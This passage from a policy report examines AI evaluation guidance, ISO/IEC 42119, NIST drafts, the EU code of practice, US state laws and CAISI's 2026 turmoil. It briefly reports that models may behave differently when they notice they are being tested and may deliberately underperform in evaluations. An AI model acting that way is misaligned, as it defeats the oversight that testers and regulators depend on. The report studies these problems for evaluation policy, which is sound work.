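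Some of the advice came from academic statistics. When a language model marks the answers, the Network suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human marks to correct a large number of automated ones. Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 answers and passes 70% of them. Human experts mark 100 of the same answers and pass 66%, while the judge passes 72% of that group. The judge's pass rate was six points too high on the answers the experts also marked, so the corrected score is 70 − 6, or 64%. The 100 human marks also help the evaluator calculate how uncertain that correction is.

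Other advice is close to what labs have reported about their own models. The Network warns that a model may behave differently if something in the test suggests it is being evaluated. It advises testers to report any case where the model says so, and to remember that a model may have noticed without mentioning it. Anthropic and Apollo Research had described this problem in published tests by 2025. The Network gives no source for the warning, which could have come from either of them or from tests by the Network's own members.

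### Whose work the Network cites

The Network's 27 sources roughly indicate whose published work officials found useful. In the count below, each source is listed under the organisation that issued it or, for research papers, the lead author's main employer.

| Origin | Sources | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 13 | UK AISI, NIST, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, European Commission |
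| Universities | 7 | Princeton, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and others |
| Companies that develop frontier models | 3 | Microsoft (2), Google DeepMind (1) |
| Non-profit organisations | 3 | METR (2), RAND (1) |
| Other companies | 1 | Pattern Labs, a security firm |

Many of the papers have authors from several organisations, so counting every author would raise the labs' share a little. The paper led by Google DeepMind also has a co-author from Anthropic, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research helped to write four of the 27. But those four papers are mainly about how to define what a test should measure and check that it does, and none is a lab's account of how it tests its own models before release.

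Miller's paper isn't on the list. For statistics, the Network cites HiBayES and another UK AISI paper, on automated judges. Cozmin Ududec, a UK AISI scientist, is an author of seven of the 27 sources, four of them with members of the Princeton group. Writing papers together may have done more than the Princeton group's formal comment to NIST to bring its work to officials' attention.

Counting citations also gives every source equal weight, although the Network mentions AI 800-2 throughout and some papers appear only in the bibliography. AI 800-2 itself reflects the centre's work with American AI companies, so the Network may have drawn on lab practice indirectly while citing only NIST.

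### What the guide leaves out

The Network wrote its guide for outside testers who are starting with existing automated tests, so the guide doesn't explain how to build new ones. It also excludes six kinds of evaluation, but suggests further reading on three of them.

| Outside the guide | Suggested reading |
|---|---|
| Red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses | None |
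| Agentic evaluations | AI 800-2, METR's protocol, the Princeton group's reliability paper, and a paper on building agent benchmarks |
| Expert assessment of professional-level tasks | None |
| Propensity evaluations | None |
| Human uplift studies | A RAND paper on testing general-purpose models |
| Open-world evaluations, an emerging approach that uses long, realistic tasks | A 2026 paper led by Princeton researchers |

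Much of the security testing described so far falls into these categories. UK AISI's attempt to get instructions for making anthrax was red-teaming, and its simulated attack on a computer network was an agentic evaluation. The DualChem project's comparison of chemistry graduates with and without a language model was an uplift study. The guide doesn't give enough detail for a new test body to run any of them.

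The Network had a practical reason to begin with automated tests, which are cheaper and easier to describe. It says that much of its advice also applies to agents, and that it may cover the excluded subjects later. But a lab's unwritten experience is most valuable in those excluded subjects, because testers there have to make more decisions that a procedure can't settle in advance.

### The draft on uplift studies

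NIST has begun work on one of these subjects. When it released AI 800-2, it said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, announced a draft, NIST SP 2400-801. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the draft can still change.

The draft covers one row of the table above, uplift studies. Red-teaming, propensity evaluations and expert assessments will still need their own guidance. The final text's value for uplift studies will depend on how precisely NIST addresses several choices that can change their results.

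One of these is the number of participants. Suppose 30% of people can complete a laboratory task without AI, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the approximate number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)²,

or about 90 people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 in each group. With 25 people in each group, which is about how many biologists OpenAI had in its 2024 study, the tester could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 67%.

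A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed an increase large enough to worry a government. Guidance could require testers to state in advance how large an increase their study could detect, and recommend that they report confidence intervals so that readers don't mistake an inconclusive study for evidence of safety.

Test results also depend on who takes part. Students are cheaper to recruit than experienced biologists, but they may lack the practical skill to use a model's advice, while the biologists may already know most of it. A tester worried about a trained attacker can't assume that a result from students applies, and two organizations that test the same model on the same tasks may get different results if they recruit different groups.

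Testers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. In 2024 it was fairly easy to separate people using the internet from people using a language model. That is harder now because search engines answer many questions with AI, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If the comparison group can use these tools, the study measures how much the new model adds to the AI people already have. Excluding the tools will probably make the same model look more dangerous, because the study then measures how much AI adds in total.

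## Has any of it reached formal standards or law?

ISO and IEC published a formal standard on testing AI systems in November 2025, but it mostly adapts ordinary software testing and doesn't give a procedure for measuring what a frontier model can do. Later parts on red-teaming and generative AI are still in preparation. The European standards for the AI Act are late and cover a different set of products. The EU's code of practice is the most demanding official text on the labs' evaluations, and independent experts wrote it in about nine months, outside the standards committees.

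### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, is writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, with the committee for software engineering. The four parts discussed here are technical specifications, a lighter kind of standard that ISO uses for subjects still in development. A technical specification needs a two-thirds vote in the committee, but not the twelve-week ballot of all ISO and IEC members.

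Part 2 is an overview, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025), a catalogue entry, describes as requirements and guidance for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series on software testing, to AI. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), a summary from a commercial testing company, lists contents including risk-based testing, documentation, tests of data quality and measures of coverage (how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests exercise). A hospital buying software to read X-rays could use this approach to decide which mistakes would hurt patients most. It would then check the data and the model before testing the whole system on the hospital's equipment.

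Part 3 covers verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) and validation (checking whether it meets the user's needs). It describes three approaches: simulation, evaluation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Formal methods are of little use for frontier models because nobody can generally prove how a large model will behave.

Both parts apply to every kind of AI system. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal for Part 8, calls their guidance high-level and points out that neither explains how to assess a generative system that answers prompts. A tester who followed both parts would have a plan, good records and reasons for choosing each test, but would still need to find the tests elsewhere.

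Part 7 covers red-teaming, including definitions, the choice of objectives and methods of attack, and procedures for planning, running and reporting an exercise. A common definition would be useful, because a cybersecurity red team usually imitates a real intruder trying to get into an organisation, while an AI red team may only type probing questions into a chatbot. But Part 7 is meant for all types of AI, from chatbots to cameras that inspect welds, so it is unlikely to explain how to test a model for hidden knowledge of nerve agents.

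Part 8 comes closest to the labs' own practice. It covers benchmarking and red-teaming for systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots and code generators. The proposal cites developers' system cards and the work of government testing institutes to justify this choice. It mentions the institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, Japan's red-teaming guide, and the software tools Inspect and Moonshot. It also reports that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants a common approach.

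The proposal mentions system cards as a place where the method appears, which is better evidence of a route from labs to a formal standard than a resemblance between two texts would be. But it doesn't identify a particular lab or card, and the mention is in the justification for starting the project, which isn't part of the eventual standard. Government testers probably had more direct influence. Singapore proposed the standard, as SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reported before an SC 42 meeting there in April 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority co-organised the meeting, belongs to the International Network and started Moonshot.

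The planned scope leaves out much of what worries governments. The proposal lists risks such as false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of private data, and mentions misuse only in general terms. It limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes poisoning a model's training data, and it does not mention agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

Part 8 also won't set figures such as a minimum number of prompts, and a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, a tester who tries 50 such prompts independently has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures. With 500 prompts, the chance is less than 1%. A tester could therefore follow the standard and report no failures only because they tried too few prompts.

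Requiring the same number of test attempts for every system would make little sense, because a shop's chatbot that occasionally recommends the wrong shoes needs less testing than a model that might explain how to culture a pathogen. Part 8 could instead require testers to state the rarest failure they had a 95% chance of seeing. They would need about 300 attempts for a failure that occurs on 1% of prompts, and about 3,000 for one that occurs on 0.1%.

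| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Latest known status | Coverage of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Overview of testing | Published November 2025 | General process for any AI system |
| 3: Verification and validation | Final production in June 2026 | General approaches for any AI system |
| 7: Red-teaming | Approved project in August 2026 | General process for any AI system |
| 8: Generative text systems | Working-group draft by June 2026 | Chatbots and similar systems; no stated method for dangerous capabilities or agents |

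### How long a part takes

ISO projects normally have 18 to 36 months to reach publication, depending on the schedule the committee chooses. Part 3 has taken longer. Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847* shows that SC 42 registered a project with the same scope, apparently Part 3 under an earlier number, in November 2022. A draft went back to the committee in October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025), and a second one reached the approval stage in February 2026. By June 2026, when ISO listed the text as being in its final weeks of production, the project had taken about 43 months, even without a ballot of the full membership.

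Part 7 is much newer. The Serbian standards body ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* gives its registration date as 15 April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still showed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Official stages can lag behind the actual work, though. In June 2026, ISO listed Part 8 at the same early stage while noting that a working group had prepared a draft.

The delay matters less for general advice than for a benchmark, which may be obsolete within a year or so. Advice to rank risks before testing, for example, will probably still be sound in 2030. Committees therefore have a reason to prefer general advice, which helps explain why the finished parts contain so little that is specific to frontier models.

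### NIST's zero draft on testing

NIST started its Zero Drafts project in March 2025 to give committees a nearly complete text at the beginning of this process. People who work on standards had told the agency that they needed some AI standards urgently, and that those standards needed expertise from people who rarely sit on committees. These demands conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST therefore consults these experts before the formal process starts, when they can contribute just by sending an email or attending a listening session.

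In July 2025 NIST released an outline of a draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025), the agency will write the full text and submit it to the American AI committee at INCITS, which may propose it to SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor to a national body.

The outline separates terms that people in AI often use interchangeably. Evaluation, the broader term, means using a documented method to judge how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a kind of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Counting a model's correct answers on a fixed set of questions is a test under this definition. An open-ended search for the best performance a model can give is an evaluation but probably not a test, because each team would search differently.

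The planned standard would describe how organisations should set objectives, turn them into things they can measure, and provide the necessary staff and money. For example, an organisation that wants a secure AI system but examines only the model would miss weaknesses in the servers and software around it. Reports would have to cover what the evaluators couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, and why the evaluators made their main choices. These requirements are sensible, and many published lab results would not meet them.

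But NIST doesn't intend to prescribe test methods. It says the field is moving too fast for a specific, technical standard, and leaves individual methods to an appendix that it expects to be incomplete. A test body could therefore follow the whole standard and still have no harness, scoring rule or pass mark that another body would recognise.

This caution doesn't fit easily with NIST's own priorities. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation from March, listed testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently needed standards and were ready for them. It listed test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard) as needing more scientific work first. The two positions are compatible if "ready" means that experts can agree on terms and general principles, which is much less than having a method that gives comparable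 results in London and Tokyo.

The project was meant to save time, but progress has been slow. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and was still turning it into a full text in March 2026. Dunietz reported the same in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, slides for a 2026 ANSI summit. NIST had still not published a full draft on testing when it updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, a year after the outline.

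The pilot's other draft, on documenting models and datasets for the public, was outlined later but reached full text first, in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) called it the first document released under the project. It is probably easier to agree on what a form should contain than on how to test a model.

If NIST submitted the testing draft in January 2027 and SC 42 took as long on it as it apparently has on Part 3, the standard would be published around August 2030. Starting from a complete text should shorten the process, but nobody knows by how much because no zero draft has gone through a committee yet.

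NIST has published a second general framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out four stages for an organisation to design its own assessment from a set of "events" and tools. It is draft guidance, separate from the zero draft, and comments closed on 6 October. Among other questions, NIST asked how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a year after the outline had proposed definitions of all four. NIST may want the two texts to agree, but the question suggests that even the definitions aren't settled.

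The zero drafts make a lab's influence easier to trace, because comments become part of the public record and NIST may credit significant contributions in the final text. It made no such promise for AI 800-2, its guidance on benchmarks. Once a full draft exists, a reader could compare it with the outline and the Frontier Model Forum's letter of September 2025 to see which of the labs' requests NIST accepted.

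### Harmonised standards for the AI Act

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could be published without a separate formal vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

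prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft standard to reach a public enquiry, also in October 2025. It supports a part of the AI Act that requires a company to have written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, and to say how often it will test. Other drafts deal more directly with what a system does. The Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance to suit the system's purpose. For instance, a company selling software to rank job applicants would have to decide, before it sees the results, how many wrong rankings are acceptable. That is close to the decision rule a proper test method needs, although the Act leaves the threshold to the company.

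The Commission asked for these standards to support the rules on high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, rather than to cover frontier models as such. A bank that builds a loan assistant on an OpenAI model may need them, but they won't cover how OpenAI should test whether the model can attack a computer network. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. It allows harmonised standards for those too, and developers can rely on a code of practice until such standards exist.

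The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It has also postponed its rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission gave the lack of finished standards as a main reason. Without them, companies would have had to interpret the legal requirements on their own and then perhaps rebuild their testing when a standard appeared.

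Sixteen extra months may still leave companies little time, because a new standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Companies also need time to change their procedures, and the outside bodies that assess some products need time to train staff. If a standard came out at the end of 2026 and the Commission took six months to cite it, only about half a year would remain for these changes before December 2027.

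### The EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took a faster route because it didn't need approval by ballot. The EU AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including people from companies, universities and campaign groups. They commented through four working groups, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. On 1 August, the Commission and the board of member states accepted it as an adequate way for companies to show compliance with the Act.

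A small group of authors can reject a comment without first getting the objector to agree, which saves months. But this also makes the result weaker evidence of broad agreement than an ISO standard. Some participants also complained about the companies' access to the chairs.

The chapter on safety and security covers frontier capabilities and requires signatories to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The code lists suitable kinds of evaluation, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies, all of which would be familiar to a lab's safety team.

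Appendix 3 says the evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A broken scoring program or leaked questions would undermine internal validity. External validity is harder to show, because a model that finds flaws in small practice programs, for example, may do much worse on the software that runs a power station. To reproduce the results, a second team needs the same data, code and conditions.

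The appendix also requires strong elicitation, meaning that evaluators should at least match what realistic attackers could get from the model and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They need enough computing power, time and access, which can include a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Companies must normally also use independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

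Labs already do some version of each of these things, but their published work meets the demands unevenly.

| Demand in the code | Closest lab practice | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Error bars; audits such as OpenAI's of SWE-bench | OpenAI found the faults after companies had relied on the scores for many months |
| External validity | Uplift studies; long tasks for agents | Few participants, and simulated targets |
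| Reproducibility | Shared code and saved logs | Published scores usually lack basic settings |
| Strong elicitation | Special harnesses; models without safeguards | Little public detail on how hard the testers tried |
| Independent evaluation | Tests by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI | Outsiders depend on the lab for access |

The largest gap is in reproducibility, and the code may not close it for outsiders, because it lets labs give the missing details to the AI Office in a confidential report on the model. A lab can therefore satisfy the regulator without giving an independent team the information it needs to repeat the test.

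The code still doesn't set out a test method, since it doesn't name a benchmark, fix a harness or specify how closely two test bodies' results should agree. It often calls for evaluations that are at least "state of the art". This avoids the problem of obsolete benchmarks, because the duty becomes stricter as testing improves, without anyone amending the text. But the labs do much of the work that defines the state of the art, and two of them could reasonably argue for quite different tests.

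Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show another way that it meets them. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

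### State laws and the auditor's problem

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, as well as practices the industry agrees on. It must also explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside parties to do so. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027.

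SB 53 refers to standards in general and leaves developers to decide which ones matter. The law therefore isn't tied to a document that may soon be out of date, and new standards can count without another vote in the legislature. But a developer can satisfy this part of the law by describing its approach, even if the standards it has chosen contain no evaluation procedure. The law also refers to industry practice, which is partly circular because the regulated companies largely determine what that practice is.

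Vague references become a bigger problem when an outsider has to audit a developer. Under the international rules for assurance work, an auditor can give an opinion only against suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Financial auditors can use accounting standards, but an auditor of a frontier lab has no formal standard for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, only three imperfect alternatives.

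The simplest approach is to audit a developer against its own framework. If the company has promised to test each major model for cyber capabilities before release, the auditor can compare the test and release dates and read the records. This would catch a company that broke its promise, but one that had promised very little would pass easily.

The auditor could instead borrow criteria from Appendix 3 of the EU code, the Network's guide or NIST AI 800-2. The auditor could then ask harder questions, such as whether the testers set some tasks aside while they refined their prompts. Two auditors could still disagree about whether the elicitation was adequate, because none of the three texts specifies how much effort is enough.

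A third possibility is for auditors to give no overall opinion. Auditors sometimes carry out checks that the parties agree on beforehand, and report only what they found. For example, they might rerun 50 tasks and record how many scores matched the company's. Readers would have to decide for themselves whether 46 matches was acceptable, but they would know exactly what the auditor had done. For now, this seems the most honest option for the technical parts of an evaluation. The checks could also show a standards committee what auditors can verify.

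### Is anyone using these texts?

The EU code is the strongest case of adoption, because companies have formally committed to a text that covers their evaluations. Signing shows only that they intend to follow it. The best evidence of whether they did would be the reports on individual models that they send to the AI Office, but the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where needed. Most researchers therefore can't check whether a lab's tests were reproducible, though the Office can.

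Some guidance has moved into formal standards. NIST says that standards have explicitly referred to its AI Risk Management Framework, and the agency has published tables matching the framework to other documents. But the framework gives advice on managing risk. The proposal for Part 8 is more relevant to evaluations, and it shows methods moving towards a standard. Labs can adopt Part 8 only once it exists, for example by publishing a system card that names it, gives the edition and lists any departures from it.

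Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and large cloud companies are certified too. To get certified, a company has an outside body examine its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. Under the standard's control on verification and validation, the company should define and document how it checks its AI systems. The auditor looks for a suitable process and evidence that staff follow it.

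A certificate is therefore weak evidence that any particular evaluation is good. A lab could document a weak biology test, run it on schedule, file the results correctly and still be certified. The process has some value, because a company that keeps good records is easier to audit and less likely to skip a test in the rush before a release. But a government buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

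Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test bodies, would be better evidence. An accreditation body normally lists the tests that an organisation is competent to perform. A chemistry laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in paint but not arsenic in water. An organisation that wanted to be accredited to measure a model's cyber capabilities would need a method precise and well validated enough for an assessor to watch and judge. It could propose its own method without waiting for SC 42, but it would have to do the validation that most AI evaluations lack.

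Buyers could create demand for such a method sooner than legislators could, because a contract can cite a technical specification as soon as it is published. A contract that cited Part 2 would require the supplier to test in an orderly way. To get comparable scores from several suppliers, the buyer would also have to specify the tasks, harness and scoring rule.

### Measuring whether a standard works

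Even widespread adoption wouldn't prove that a standard had improved anything. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026), an emeritus professor at New York University, found no formal or shared way to measure how standards affect innovation and trust. Her earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quoted NIST's finding that most standards organisations don't track the impact of their standards after finishing them.

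Lane proposes starting with a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how the work is supposed to lead to its goal. For a standard on red-teaming, the inputs would be money and experts' time, the activities would be meetings and drafting, and the output would be a published text. If test bodies then used it, their reports might become more complete and their results more alike. The eventual goal would be for governments and customers to be able to rely on those results. Writing down each step shows where the process failed. If nobody uses a standard, for instance, Lane notes that people may not have heard of it or that it may not suit their needs, and publicity could fix only the first problem.

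In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane warned that asking for standards will produce plenty of them but won't get them adopted. She thinks standards that solve a practical problem have a better chance than those without a clear use. By that reasoning, a standard that helped two bodies work out why their scores differ would be more likely to be adopted than another general framework.

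A standard's effect is hard to measure because the organisations that adopt it first often differ from the rest. They may have helped write it, or may already have had better testing teams. Suppose that before a standard comes out, 20% of future adopters' test reports include all the settings needed to repeat the test, compared with 10% of other organisations' reports. Two years later, the figures are 50% and 30%.

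The adopters have improved by 30 points, and they are now 20 points ahead of the others. Neither figure is a good estimate of the standard's effect. The others improved by 20 points without it, perhaps because journals or customers began to demand more detail, and the adopters would probably have benefited from the same pressure. A better estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(50 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 10 points.

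This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the standard, which may be wrong. If the adopters' better teams were already improving faster, even 10 points is too high. Organisations may also follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

Agreement between test bodies would be a better measure of a standard for evaluations than the number of complete reports. Complete reports are easy to count, but they can describe poor tests. Measuring agreement would require several bodies to test the same model before and after the standard came out. Lane acknowledges that full studies can be expensive, although those that use existing data can be quite cheap. She cites an example from another field, a US plan for a national AI research resource that set aside $5 million a year for outside evaluation, just over 1% of its six-year budget of $2.6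 billion.

AI standards usually come after the technology, so researchers can record how people test before a standard exists. They could still do this directly for Parts 7 and 8 if they began before ISO publishes the texts, but for Part 2 they would have to reconstruct testing practices from old system cards and papers.

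## Can government institutes keep and use the expertise they acquire?

Getting a test method through an international committee can take three years, and someone who understands the method has to defend it throughout. In the United States, CAISI's staff are well placed to do this because they test unreleased models at the same time as the labs' own scientists. But in 2026 the centre lost two directors in about three months, reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments of models, and came under closer White House control. UK AISI has more money and more visible results but, like CAISI, needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

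### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then called CAISI. He was out within days, but accounts differ on how and why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction and had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining.

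*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he started the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Washington Post's account that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

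Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". This dispute makes the reported motive plausible, but the Commerce Department didn't mention Anthropic in its own explanation.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. NDTV reported that the administration did not say why he left.

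Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, took over as acting director of CAISI about three weeks after he became director of NIST. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still didn't have one. CAISI normally reports to the director of NIST, so Raman now oversees his own work there while running the rest of the agency.

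The centre probably lost little testing skill directly through these leadership changes. Burns didn't stay long enough to teach anyone, Fall's background was in managing research, and Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July. The Associated Press mentions other departures but not how many people left or what their jobs were.

The damage to recruitment may be greater. A scientist at Anthropic who is considering a job at CAISI now has reason to fear being removed within a week for having worked at Anthropic. If the reported motive is right, the White House removed Burns because of the experience that made him useful. Frequent changes of director also make standards harder to finish, since each new director can move staff to other work mid-project.

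### Money and vacancies

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI. In July, Transformer put UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's. It counted about $15 million for CAISI this year, which implies a similar UK AISI budget of a little under $90 million.

The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan, which the centre can spend over two years. Transformer's ratio is therefore a better guide to what each institute can do this year, and the Associated Press's to their regular funding.

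UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small but gives no total. With almost six times the money, UK AISI can spend up to twice as much per employee. Some of that money can pay for computing, and the amount of computing available limits how often a tester can repeat a long task.

CAISI has six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. On 30 September 2026, when NIST last updated the recruitment page, none of them was hiring. The only opening was a research associateship with the applied systems team. The associateship takes applicants twice a year through the National Academies.

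NIST gives no reason for the lack of vacancies. The teams may be full, the money may have run out, or new posts may be waiting for a permanent director. Without new hires, an experienced tester who leaves now has no successor to train. Even if nobody leaves, the centre needs new people from the labs, because its current staff's knowledge of lab practice goes out of date.

Two of these teams matter particularly for standards. The partnerships team writes guidelines, works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards and deals with international standards organisations. The applied systems team runs uplift studies and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

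Both have to compete with the centre's other work. Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, so an even split of its regular budget would provide less than $600,000 for each. Standards work is probably among the easiest to postpone, because a committee draft can usually wait for the next meeting, while a lab's release date sets a firm deadline for testing its model.

Members of Congress have proposed more money for the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, still only about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors hadn't introduced it by July.

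Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear what form their work on AI will take.

### What stopped in June and what continued

In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times report. The halt was to last while the government carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. The centre continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

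On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that the centre's reports help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The letter cites two assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. NDTV also mentions an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but gives no date, so it is unclear whether it came out before or after the halt.

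All of these are open-weight models, which CAISI can download and test without the developer's permission. It gives its findings on unreleased American models to the companies in confidence. The halt therefore stopped the assessments that the centre was most free to publish.

The Associated Press's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is probably too broad. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre, and on 24 November NIST published NIST SP 2400-801, draft guidance on uplift studies. NIST also launched a separate testing programme in July, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

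But the administration is also withholding information about how it plans to test models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined in early November to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework. In September, it had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

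| Work | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISSI's public assessments of particular models | Reportedly halted |
| CAISSI's internal testing | Continued, according to unnamed sources |
| NIST guidance on evaluation methods | Continued, with a draft on uplift studies in November |
| Benchmarks built with partners | Continued, with Scale AI publishing DualChem in October |
| Key documents on the voluntary testing framework | Withheld by the administration |

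Committees need published work they can cite. The proposal for Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, for example, cites as evidence joint tests that government institutes had made public. Committee members can't cite a private briefing, and foreign experts can't read a classified procedure.

More American testing may soon be classified. The June order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Even if the process produces excellent methods, a test body in Germany or Japan couldn't follow them unless the US government declassified them.

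Institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret, because criminals could learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into networks and which prompts get past its safeguards. But officials could withhold those details and still publish much of the method, including the scoring rule, the number of attempts and how they calculated uncertainty. They could also demonstrate the harness on harmless tasks.

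Restarting the old reports wouldn't give committees all of this. NDTV noted in July that the centre had revealed little about how it evaluates language models, even though it had published assessments of several.

### Closer to the White House

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report published by CNA on 12 October and based on The Information's reporting, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier, around April, to help manage the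 centre.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same plan or a later version of it. Both reports rely mainly on unnamed officials, and neither shows that anyone has changed a test result.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

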